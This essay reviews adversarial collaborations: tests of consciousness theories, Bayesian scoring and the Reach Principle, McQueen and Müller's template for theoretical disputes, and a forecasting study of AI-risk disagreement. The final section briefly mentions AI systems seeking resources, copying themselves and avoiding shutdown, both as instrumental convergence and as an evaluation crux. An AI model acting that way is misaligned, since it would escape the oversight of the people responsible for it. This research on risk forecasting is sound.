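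IIT's prediction is the riskier one. In the 1990s Srimant Tripathy, who is now on the team, and two colleagues tested a different hypothesis about the blind spot and found little or no distortion. A clear shrinkage would surprise most people who knew that work.

### Patients with damage to the visual cortex

*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment on people with a blind region, or scotoma, caused by damage to the visual cortex. Participants see dots on either side of the blind region and compare the distance between them with a distance in the healthy part of their vision. According to IIT, the connections in the damaged cortex gave that region its extent in experience, so distances across it should seem shorter. Active inference predicts no change, and neurorepresentationalism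 predicts none or a modest shortening. The researchers hope to recruit 24 patients at each of two sites.

Haun and colleagues analyse each patient separately. If most show a shortening, the result favours IIT. If most show no change, it favours active inference. A mixture favours neurorepresentationalism, but noise could also produce one. In the team's simulation of an attentive participant over 300 trials, the estimates typically missed the true value by about 4%. If every patient experienced a shortening of 5%, the test would detect it in some and miss it in others. The result would then favour neurorepresentationalism, although IIT does not require a shortening larger than 5%.

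The original preregistration also lacked this rule for reading the results. Haun and colleagues published it in November 2026, more than three years after they began collecting data, and they were still recruiting when they submitted the article. Abbatecola and colleagues had expected results by the end of 2025, but Intrepid does not appear to have published results from any of its experiments yet.

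### A test that everyone can accept

In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), Intrepid members Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues warn that every theory in an adversarial collaboration needs a prediction about every experiment, which can lead to compromises that test only a peripheral prediction, for example about one kind of neural response. They add that a theory that is not the main target may need auxiliary assumptions before it predicts anything, and its proponents then have little confidence in the prediction.

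They try to compensate by running several experiments that put different theories at risk. The table gives the main predictions and confidence levels that Robinson and colleagues list. "Effect" means the result that the experiment's target theory predicts.

| Experiment | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing quiet neurons in mice | effect (high) | no change (high) | no change (medium) |
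| Space across gaps in vision | effect (medium) | effect or no change (high) | no change (medium) |
| Moving the eyes to a hidden picture | effect or no change (low) | effect or no change (medium) | effect (high) |

Only the mouse experiment has two theories making opposite predictions with high confidence. In the eye-movement experiment, a moving pattern makes a face at the edge of vision disappear from awareness. The participant then either looks towards the face or keeps their eyes still while the display moves to give the eye the same input. All three theories can explain people noticing the face sooner when they move their eyes, but finding no difference would count against active inference.

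Even then, the result might not count against the theory's core claim, which is that conscious content never changes without active inference. Robinson and colleagues explain that nobody can test this directly, because a person with no active inference might have to be unconscious. Even participants who keep still can shift their attention. The experiment therefore tests a weaker consequence, that less active inference should make changes in awareness slower or harder.

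Robinson and colleagues ask readers not to judge the theories until the consortium has combined all the results. This is reasonable because the experiments have such different targets, but it also gives proponents of a theory that does badly in one experiment a reason to wait for the next.

### From predictions to a score

Intrepid's method for combining results comes from *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023). Corcoran and his colleagues argue that neuroscientists have made little use of adversarial collaboration because they worry too much about falsifying theories. Few experiments refute a theory outright, but many make one theory somewhat more credible than another, and that evidence can accumulate.

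The scheme starts before the data come in. The team turns each theory's predictions into a statistical model, which states how probable the theory makes each possible size of effect. After the experiment, the team calculates how probable the data are under each theory, averaged over all the effects the theory allowed:

P(data | theory) = sum over possible effects of P(data | effect) × P(effect | theory).

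Dividing this number for one theory by the number for its rival gives the Bayes factor. The team then multiplies the Bayes factors from different experiments, provided that each new calculation accounts for the earlier data.

Suppose the three theories gave the following probabilities for the blind-spot experiment. The numbers are invented, because the real predictions include only directions and levels of confidence.

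| Shrinkage of space | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| small | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| large | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Finding a large shrinkage would favour IIT over either rival by 10 to 1. Finding none would favour active inference over neurorepresentationalism by only about 1.5 to 1, because both theories allowed for that result. A theory that allows many outcomes has to spread its probability among them, so it gains little support from any one. A precise prediction is riskier but gives the theory more support if it is right.

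A small shrinkage would barely favour neurorepresentationalism over IIT, by 0.40 to 0.35. But if IIT's proponents had given that outcome a probability of 0.60, the same data would favour IIT by 1.5 to 1. Somebody has to turn "medium confidence" into a number, and that choice can decide which theory scores higher. For the score to mean much, the theorists should agree on the numbers before anyone sees the results.

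The consortium also seems not to have firmly committed to the scheme. Abbatecola and colleagues write that they will use it, but Robinson and colleagues write only that such an analysis may follow.

### How an auxiliary assumption absorbs a failure

For a simpler example of what happens when a prediction fails, suppose a result has a probability of 0.7 under theory A and 0.4 under its rival, theory B. If the result appears, the odds on A are multiplied by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Someone who started at even odds would end up 64% sure of A after a success and 33% sure after a failure.

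Now suppose that A's prediction depends on an auxiliary assumption, that the instrument is sensitive enough to detect the effect. Everyone thinks this is 75% likely. If the instrument is good enough, A gives the result a probability of 0.8. If it isn't, A gives it only 0.4, the same as B gives it in either case. The overall probability under A is still 0.7, because

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

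If the predicted result fails to appear, someone who believes in A now has two possible explanations. Either the instrument was good enough and the result still failed to appear, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, or the instrument was not good enough and the result failed to appear, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. These are equally likely, so the believer's confidence in the instrument should fall from 75% to 50%. The odds on A still fall to half their earlier value. They would have fallen to a third (0.2/0.6) if everyone had been certain of the instrument, but now a poor instrument could also explain the failure.

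Doubt about the instrument also weakens the evidence from a success. If the instrument were known to be sound, a success would double the odds on A, but with a doubtful instrument it multiplies them by only 1.75. Proponents tend to forget this. They treat the instrument as sound after a success and double the odds, but after a failure they decide it must have been faulty and leave the odds alone. One success and one failure should multiply the odds by 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, a slight loss for A, but the proponents' method doubles them.

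An independent check of the instrument before the experiment would make it harder to blame the instrument for an unwelcome result. Where nobody can check the assumption, the parties can at least record how much they trust it before they see the result.

### The Reach Principle

In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) calls this pattern a "one-way evidential ratchet". Proponents credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on the electrodes, the frequency band or the analysis. They can do this whenever people wait until they have seen a result to decide which part of the theory it concerns.

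Chis-Ciure, who works on consciousness at the University of Sussex, proposes the Reach Principle, under which a success supports a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against that claim or a deeper one. A claim is deeper the more the theory would change if the claim were given up. Giving up an instrument changes a theory little, while giving up a core claim turns it into a different theory.

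Part of his argument is mathematical. In the worked example, theory A made success more probable than B did by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and made failure less probable by the same amount. This always balances, because the probabilities that each theory assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 1:

sum over outcomes of [P(outcome | A) − P(outcome | B)] = 0.

If one outcome of a test would raise the odds on theory A, some other outcome must lower them, so a test that could not have counted against A cannot support it.

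The proof works only where someone has written down the probabilities, and nobody has done this for the core claims of IIT or workspace theory. For such cases, Chis-Ciure argues that the subject of a test cannot depend on its result. Two groups of proponents might defend the same theory and run the same experiment. One group would apply any result, good or bad, to the theory's proposal about the brain, while the other would credit a success to the core claim and blame a failure on the instrument. Their data and statistics would be identical, so readers can detect the difference only if both groups have to state their policy beforehand.

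Readers also can't infer the reach of a test from a prediction's importance to the theory. In *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024), Negro judged Cogitate's predictions to be fairly peripheral, because they depend on many auxiliary assumptions about the brain. Two years later, Negro and several colleagues mapped how IIT's claims depend on one another and found that Cogitate's third prediction was the most central of the neural predictions. Chis-Ciure thinks both judgements may be right, since they measure different things. Neither judgement determines what a successful prediction would support.

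Chis-Ciure therefore wants every preregistration to include a table with a row for each possible outcome. Each row lists what that outcome would count against and, separately, what the proponents have agreed to change if it occurs. The two entries are separate because proponents may reasonably keep a claim even when a result counts against it. The preregistration should also specify what a success would support, which failure would correspond to it, what both sides assume, and how strong the data must be before anyone declares an outcome. He calls the table the Measure Centrality Index 2.0. The first version, which he published with Lucia Melloni and a third colleague in 2024, ranked measures by how much of a theory would have to change if a prediction based on them failed, but it did not limit what a success could support.

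### Cogitate's third prediction

Chis-Ciure applies his framework to the prediction about synchronisation, which failed for both theories. The table below shows what the parties might have agreed in advance for IIT. It is only an illustration because, as he points out, nobody can now reconstruct the real table without settling questions that the parties still dispute.

| Possible outcome | Would support | Would count against | Proponents would |
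|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation lasts as long as the picture | the proposal that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised during an experience | nothing in IIT | keep the proposal |
| No lasting synchronisation, with enough electrodes in the right places | nothing in IIT | the same proposal | revise or withdraw it |
| Lasting synchronisation, but only at low frequencies | nothing until a new experiment confirms it | the claim that the rhythm is fast | state a new prediction and test it |
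| Too few usable electrodes | nothing | nothing | collect more data |

Neither IIT's mathematics nor workspace theory's core claim appears in any of these rows, so no outcome could have supported or damaged either.

The actual preregistration had criteria for passing and failing, and it included some of the assumptions that both sides accepted, scattered through the document. It did not state what a success would support or which claims a failure would count against. It was also inconsistent, because the summary table required synchronisation for pictures of every duration while the detailed plans left out the shortest ones. The table also did not limit the prediction to gamma rhythms, although the published article describes it as a prediction about gamma. When IIT's proponents later suggested that the synchronisation might occur at lower frequencies, nobody could point to a rule on whether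 that would have counted as a success.

Separating the parts of the theory in this way narrows the argument over the failure. IIT's proponents and the neutral team disagree only about whether the data, with so few electrodes in early visual areas, were good enough for the result to count as a failure. Even if they were, the failure counts only against the proposal about synchronisation, not against the deeper parts of the theory.

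A success would have had no such limit, because IIT's proponents could have claimed support for the whole theory and no document would have contradicted them. Chis-Ciure finds an example in Stanislas Dehaene's published response, which treated IIT's core as untested but credited the successes of Dehaene's own theory to workspace theory as a whole and blamed its failures on measurement. IIT's proponents were no more careful. They claimed support for the view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness, though no outcome of the experiment could have counted against it.

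### Is it rational to blame the instrument?

The strongest challenge to the Reach Principle comes from the Bayesian reasoning that Intrepid uses. As Chis-Ciure notes, Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston argue that a theorist can rationally attribute a surprising result to mitigating factors and change her mind as little as possible. In the worked example, the believer in theory A was right to lose some confidence in the instrument. More auxiliary assumptions connect a core claim to the data than connect a prediction about electrodes to the data, so a surprising result should often reduce confidence in the core claim very little.

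Suppose a core claim is compatible with many accounts of how the brain works. A predicted result might then have a probability of 0.52 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Failure to find it multiplies the odds on the claim by only 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, though the particular account under test may lose most of its credibility. A rule that made proponents give up the core claim after such a failure would be irrational.

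Chis-Ciure replies that his rule doesn't require this. Proponents may put most of the blame on an auxiliary assumption and keep their core claim whatever happens. But to claim that a success supports the core, they must have recorded at least one outcome that would have counted against it, even slightly. This example includes such an outcome, so the principle allows them to claim support. He concludes that the objection is a good reason to write down the full probability model, and that until someone does, public claims should stay within the recorded limits.

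His reply works, but it also shows that the principle alone settles only which claim a success may support, not how strongly. In the example, a success multiplies the odds on the core claim by only 0.52/0.50 = 1.04. Proponents who registered this tiny risk could still follow the rule and announce that the experiment had supported the core of their theory. Chis-Ciure accepts that the size of the support has to come from a probability model or some other account of evidence. He also accepts that a complete model would make his principle unnecessary, because it would already show how much each part of the theory gains or loses. Consciousness researchers have no such model that all sides accept, so for now they need both a record of what is at risk and an estimate of how much.

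Theories can still develop when results are scored with the table. Chis-Ciure lets proponents revise whatever they like, but he treats the revised theory as a successor. The successor keeps direct support only for the parts that did not change, and the failure stays on the record of the earlier version. By this standard, the workspace theory in the new animal studies is a successor to the one that Cogitate tested, because it no longer firmly predicts ignition when a picture disappears. It may be a better theory, but the revised part needs support from new experiments.

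Intrepid's blind-spot experiment has the same gap as Cogitate. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun et al., 2025), which all three lead theorists co-wrote, gives examples of how predictions can concern core or auxiliary parts of each theory. But the blind-spot protocol does not assign each outcome to one of those parts. IIT's prediction that perceived space shrinks across the blind spot assumes that neurons in the blind-spot patch are connected differently from their neighbours. If people judge distances across the blind spot correctly, Tononi could keep his core claim and conclude that the connections are more ordinary than he had thought. If he would interpret a failed prediction that way, then a successful one would not support the core claim either.

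## Disputes that no experiment can settle: McQueen and Müller's template

Writing down in advance what each outcome would count against only helps when an experiment can test the disagreement. No brain recording could have settled whether integrated information theory deserves to be called science, and no measurement will show that a definition is the right one or that an argument has a gap. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a procedure for such cases. Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University in California, and Markus Müller, a physicist at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna, published it in July 2026 after several years of criticising each other's theories.

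### Why an argument is harder to referee than an experiment

Dehaene and Tononi could argue about why Cogitate had not found the synchronisation they predicted, but they could not change that result. In a dispute about concepts, the closest thing to a result is someone finding an argument convincing, and the disputants are the ones who must be convinced. If one argument fails, a proponent can look for another.

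Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, calls this approach "lawyerly". A lawyerly opponent moves on to new reasons when his old ones are defeated, whereas an open opponent gives the reasons that actually sustain his view and changes his mind if they are defeated. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, has taken part in several empirical adversarial collaborations, and two others failed early because the sides lacked common ground. In one of those two, he thought his opponent had agreed that an earlier unpublished study was a poor test. The opponent secretly kept collecting data for that study, got a significant result, quickly had it accepted by a journal, and then saw no need for further evidence.

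An agreement about arguments is even easier to evade than one about an experiment. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026), a guide for academics, recommends the method mainly for empirical questions. It warns that conceptual and moral disagreements are less likely to benefit unless the parties can find a factual claim in them to test.

Mathematics is an exception because proofs replace empirical evidence in formal work, as the philosopher Justin Sytsma notes in a commentary on Schwitzgebel's essay. But most philosophical disputes don't come down to a proof. McQueen and Müller found no philosophy journal article that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute. Philosophers have published many debate books, but in most, each side writes its own essays and replies, much like the exchanges Kahneman complained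 about.

### The five steps

The template requires an advocate, who defends a theory T, and a critic. T can also be a single argument, a proof or a policy proposal.

1. The two identify the weak points of T and agree on what evidence or reasoning would be enough to change their views.
2. The critic formulates the strongest version of T in his own words and practises defending it, for example in talks. The advocate corrects his mistakes.
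3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate checks that none of them rests on a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate answers the objections with concepts and arguments from existing publications on T. The two repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as they need to.
5. The project ends when at least one of them makes a concession, which they publish.

To succeed, the project must yield "substantive insights into theory T" that go well beyond what others have already published. McQueen and Müller describe two main ways to do this. In outcome 5a, the critic concedes that T can answer an objection without revision, but only through a novel and non-obvious argument from its existing commitments. In outcome 5b, the advocate concedes that T's existing concepts are not enough to answer an objection, so T must be revised or supplemented. Some objections may lead to 5a and others to 5b.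 If the advocate can answer every objection straightforwardly, the collaboration has not succeeded and has nothing worth publishing.

Neither side has to give up its overall position. McQueen and Müller consider it unrealistic to demand that in deep theoretical disputes. Step 4 partly serves the same purpose as preregistration. The advocate has to argue from what is already in print, so he can't quietly change the theory and claim it was always that way.

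### A theory without an external world

The collaboration began with a $31,728 grant from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), according to Chapman University's *Studying Consciousness and the Quantum* (2020). FQXi's project summary, *Mathematical models of idealism and dualism*, compares the method to a trial in which the jury hears both prosecution and defence. The collaboration produced McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, where McQueen acts as critic and Müller as advocate.

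McQueen is a realist, who believes that reality is fundamentally a physical world governed by laws. Müller's theory, Algorithmic Idealism, starts from the observer and has two postulates. The first is that everything about a person at a given moment is contained in a "self state", an abstract pattern that includes current experiences and unconscious memories. The pattern belongs to no particular brain or place. The second is that a person in self state x moves at random into another state y, with the probability P(y | x) that an ideal method of learning from experience would assign to y.

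In the simplest version, a self state is a string of zeros and ones that grows one digit at a time. Continuations that fit a short computer program are more likely, so after a very long run of ones, the next digit is almost certain to be a one. Müller has proved that, in this version, a person's experiences may in the long run look as if they came from an external world with computable laws. The simpler such a world is, the higher the guaranteed minimum probability that this happens.

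Müller argues that his theory solves the Boltzmann brain problem. In some cosmological models, the universe lasts so long that random fluctuations assemble brains with false memories, and these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If each of us is equally likely to be any of the observers who share our present experience, we are probably Boltzmann brains. But then our memories are probably false, including our memories of the physics that led to this conclusion.

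Müller replies that it makes no sense to ask which of these brains a person is, because they all represent the same self state. A person can only ask what will happen next. "Business as usual" is a simpler continuation than suddenly disintegrating in hot radiation, so it is far more probable, however many Boltzmann brains exist.

### One objection from start to finish

McQueen doubted that a Boltzmann brain's state could count as business as usual. A self state has to contain more than conscious experience, or it could not make waking from dreamless sleep likely. Müller had made the same point in a 2020 article, with the example of an insect crawling across the edge of a table. The insect may not be aware of the edge, but its nervous system contains enough information about it to make falling likely. By the same reasoning, a Boltzmann brain should contain traces of the surrounding chaos that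 would make disintegration likely. Müller could define the state to exclude those traces, but McQueen thought this would be ad hoc.

Müller answered with an argument from thermodynamics. The information that a brain A and its surroundings B contain about each other is

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB),

where S is entropy, a measure of disorder. Nearly all Boltzmann brains arise in the most disordered way possible, in which the entropy of the whole equals the sum of the entropies of the parts, so I is close to zero. It is like tossing one coin a hundred times and then another. The first list of results doesn't help anyone guess the second. The insect is different because it and the table belong to the same orderly world. Müller accepted that McQueen's conclusion would follow for a Boltzmann brain that did contain information about its surroundings, but argued that hardly any do.

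This answers the objection as McQueen first put it, but it exposes another gap. The theory gives the chances that follow from a complete self state, while a person has access only to the conscious part of that state. Müller conceded that earlier publications had not discussed this enough, and that how people should form expectations from partial knowledge is still an open question. His reply also relies on what is true of the vast majority of Boltzmann brains, although such counts are irrelevant in his theory to what a person should expect. He could say that he mentioned the count only because the cosmologists' argument starts from it. But anyone who wonders which complete state lies behind her present experience has to weigh the possibilities, and the article doesn't explain how.

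McQueen's other objection was that it is unclear what the theory's probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from state to state, then when a person is duplicated, the self can enter only one copy, leaving the other without one. If there is no such self, it is unclear who makes the transition. Müller replied that the theory needs only self states, and that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. He conceded that the comparison has limits, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and compare results, which is not generally possible with his private predictions.

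### Did the collaboration meet its own condition?

McQueen and Müller judge their collaboration a success. They consider both objections valid, but say that answering them takes further clarification and no change to the postulates. They don't say whether this is outcome 5a or 5b. Müller's reply introduced a distinction between self states that mislead a person about her whole situation and those that merely surprise her now and then. This distinction could count as a novel argument from the published theory or as a new conceptual resource. McQueen signed the joint evaluation and so accepted that counting Boltzmann brains is no reason to believe that one is a Boltzmann brain. But when he writes as the critic, he never says that Müller has answered him, and the introduction leaves readers to decide whether the theory has met the challenges.

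Their main reason for calling the project a success is also odd. They write that it brought out a difference between physicists, who want predictions, and philosophers, who want to know what the terms in a theory mean. That is an insight into the two disputants, but the condition requires insights into the theory. The clarification about partial knowledge of one's self state fits the condition better.

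Step 1 requires the two sides to agree in advance on which arguments would change their minds, but the article also doesn't list any such arguments. This may be because the template partly came later. McQueen and Müller say it systematises a procedure that emerged from their projects, so the realism dispute illustrates the template but is not an independent test of it.

An outside assessment, Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), is more reserved. Sienicki concludes that the collaboration settles none of the open questions about the theory but identifies the right ones. One is whether the theory resolves the paradoxes or only replaces the usual assumptions about observers with a new basic law. Sienicki thanks Müller for comments on an earlier version.

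### A dispute with a proof

In the pair's other project, McQueen was the advocate. He and the philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that consciousness makes quantum superpositions collapse, so that a system in a combination of two states settles into one of them. The more the two states differ as experiences, the faster the collapse should be. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) used IIT to compare the conscious states of a system with only two parts. They proved that a single collapse operator, the mathematical term that drives the collapse, cannot make the speed of collapse depend only on how much the states differ. The system's four states differ from one another like the corners of a square, but a single operator has to place them along a line. Using more operators solves the problem, but a general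 recipe needs 27 even for this tiny system and 99 for its quantum version. This weakens the claim that the proposal would be especially easy to test, though it doesn't refute the proposal itself.

Readers can check this result without relying on anyone's concession, and they can also find mistakes. For example, the article says the four states span three dimensions, but the matrices it gives for them lie in a plane, so two operators would be enough for this system. This mistake does not affect the main proof.

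### What a concession is worth

Without a proof, a concession shows only that one person could not find a better argument. The template partly allows for this, since the critic concedes only that his objections have not forced a revision "in the time allotted to the collaboration". A sharper critic, or the same one a year later, might force one. An advocate may also give up on a theory that someone else could have defended. The second step makes misunderstandings less likely, but a critic who spends months defending a theory may start to take its assumptions for granted.

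The publication rule could also distort the record. If ten pairs use the template and the advocate easily answers every objection in six cases, readers would see only the other four and might conclude that theories usually struggle against their critics. The rule also gives two people who have worked together for years a reason to find their arguments novel. McQueen and Müller defend the rule as a way to ensure a tangible result, but they don't discuss these problems.

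Richter and Steinert, in *Can coercion in psychiatry be justified?*, avoided this problem by publishing both their agreements and their disagreements. Richter wants to abolish coercion in psychiatry and Steinert does not. They listed ten statements they agreed on, six they disputed, and nine they agreed on in principle but drew different conclusions from. For example, both accept that psychiatric diagnoses are not valid. Richter concludes that coercion has no medical basis, while Steinert thinks the patient's capacity to consent is what matters. Neither had to concede anything, so the lists show where they differ without challenging either position. They also point out that others in their camps may not share their views.

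A neutral mediator could make the verdict on a theoretical collaboration more credible, but in the template the mediator is optional and only keeps the dialogue constructive and resolves procedural disputes. The physicist Ian Durham mediated the project on quantum collapse, while the article on realism doesn't mention a mediator. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads and pushed busy people to meet deadlines. One participant in their study went further and recommended "a third independent party who can write an independent viewpoint".

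A mediator with that task could check whether an argument was new and whether the project had met its condition for success. The mediator's verdict would still be an opinion, but it would come from someone who had not spent years on either side. Such a person may be hard to find in a small field such as theoretical AI alignment, where most people who can follow the argument may already have taken a side.

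## Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century is a factual question, unlike the conceptual disputes that McQueen and Müller had in mind. But nobody can test it by experiment, and the answer may not come until 2100. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the question and asked them to look for nearer-term events that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article on the project, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Philip Tetlock, who proposed the collaboration on implicit bias in 2009, is a co-author.

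The project followed a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022. The participants included experts on AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had worked together for months, with rewards for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither had persuaded the other much. Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, or that nobody able to make it well had taken part.

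### Two camps, eight weeks

For the new project, the institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

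Both camps forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The work lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics had extra reading and question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion became combative.

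The table shows the forecasts of existential catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded.

| Camp | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because six members of the concerned camp lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the public and political response to AI that spring, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and regulators had begun to pay attention. Only one mentioned better understanding an argument, which was about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and their average fell slightly although their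 median rose.

In psychology, about a third of the participants who responded to Isch and colleagues reported some change of belief, but they were relying on memory. The institute has better evidence because it recorded every forecast before and after the discussions, and it found hardly any persuasion.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. Both camps listed these reasons for scepticism: killing everyone is hard, many things would have to go wrong, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. As reasons for concern, both listed the fast pace of progress and the lack of any known way to align a powerful system. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

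Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute. That evidence is weakened a little because the sceptics left out a claim that was on the concerned camp's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed the omission. The claim is close to the centre of the disagreement, as the argument about the burden of proof shows.

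Commenters also disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics largely keeping their views. One argued that if a long chain of reasoning fails to persuade careful people who have studied it for many hours, its defenders should trust it less. Another replied that the institute had picked these people because they were sceptical. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical camp thought the result was still somewhat informative, since sceptics could have started with low estimates and raised them by a few points after finding holes in their earlier thinking. That seems right, but the concerned camp's result is informative for the same reason, since its members also heard strong objections and mostly kept their views.

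### How to score a crux

In this project, a crux is a question whose answer by 2030 would change someone's forecast for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. It also developed four questions meant to take about an hour each to forecast. One of the four ran to 2070, and the rest to 2030.

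For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then calculated what they must believe if it did not happen. Take a concerned participant with the pseudonym Yael. She put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%. She also gave a 31.5% chance that, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If evaluators did find this, she would put the risk at 30.5%. Her forecast today has to be the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their chances, so without such a finding it must be

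(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4%.

*Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It uses a standard measure of uncertainty,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

with logarithms to base 10. H is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. The value of information is the uncertainty the person has now, minus the average uncertainty she expects to have afterwards:

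H(now) − [P(yes) × H(if yes) + P(no) × H(if no)].

For Yael this is 0.2337 − (0.315 × 0.2671 + 0.685 × 0.2137) = 0.0032. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2337 of her uncertainty, so learning the answer to the crux is worth about 1.4% as much.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has only 0.0034 of uncertainty to remove. The sceptics' scores are therefore tiny in absolute terms, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare the camps by percentage of the maximum possible score.

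*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. Yael's counterpart is Blake, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%. He gave the evaluators' finding a 15% chance, and it would barely move him, to 0.22% if it came and 0.196% if it did not. The two start 22.7 points apart. They would be 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. To weight the two cases, the institute combines their estimates of the crux into one, by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

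0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Their percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points, where the plain average gives about 4.6%.

In this example, the gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks the finding less likely than Yael does, and so gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure her. By her own estimates, Yael expects her forecast to stay the same on average, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is 22.9 again. If they had agreed on the finding's probability, the expected gap in points would have stayed the same.

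An ideal crux is an event that one side thinks is much more likely than the other does, and that both would interpret in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. They disagree about the risk only because they disagree about growth, so by 2030 they would agree. Rosenberg and colleagues found no crux like this among the real participants.

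### The best questions they found

The table gives the groups' median answers for five of the cruxes. For comparison, the groups' starting forecasts were 25% and 0.1%. The last column is for the pair of opponents ranked in the middle on each question.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Forecast of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) | Expected effect on the gap |
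|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | narrows by 5.4% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | narrows by 2.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | narrows by 0.6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | widens by 2.0% |
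| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | widens by 10.3% |

The question about evaluators was the best one for bringing people together. It covers ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or any similar group. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. The next best question ranked first for seven pairs.

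Even with this question, most of the expected convergence comes from years passing without a positive finding, which would lower the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's forecast by ten, but that sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The concerned camp disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous systems were arriving early. Others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time, or expected the finding to push governments to act. These reactions roughly cancelled out, so the median in the table doesn't move.

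Low forecasts also limit how much any crux can be expected to change them. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Sceptics could name events that would alarm them, such as AI systems killing large and growing numbers of people on two separate occasions, but they thought these events so unlikely that the questions about them scored badly.

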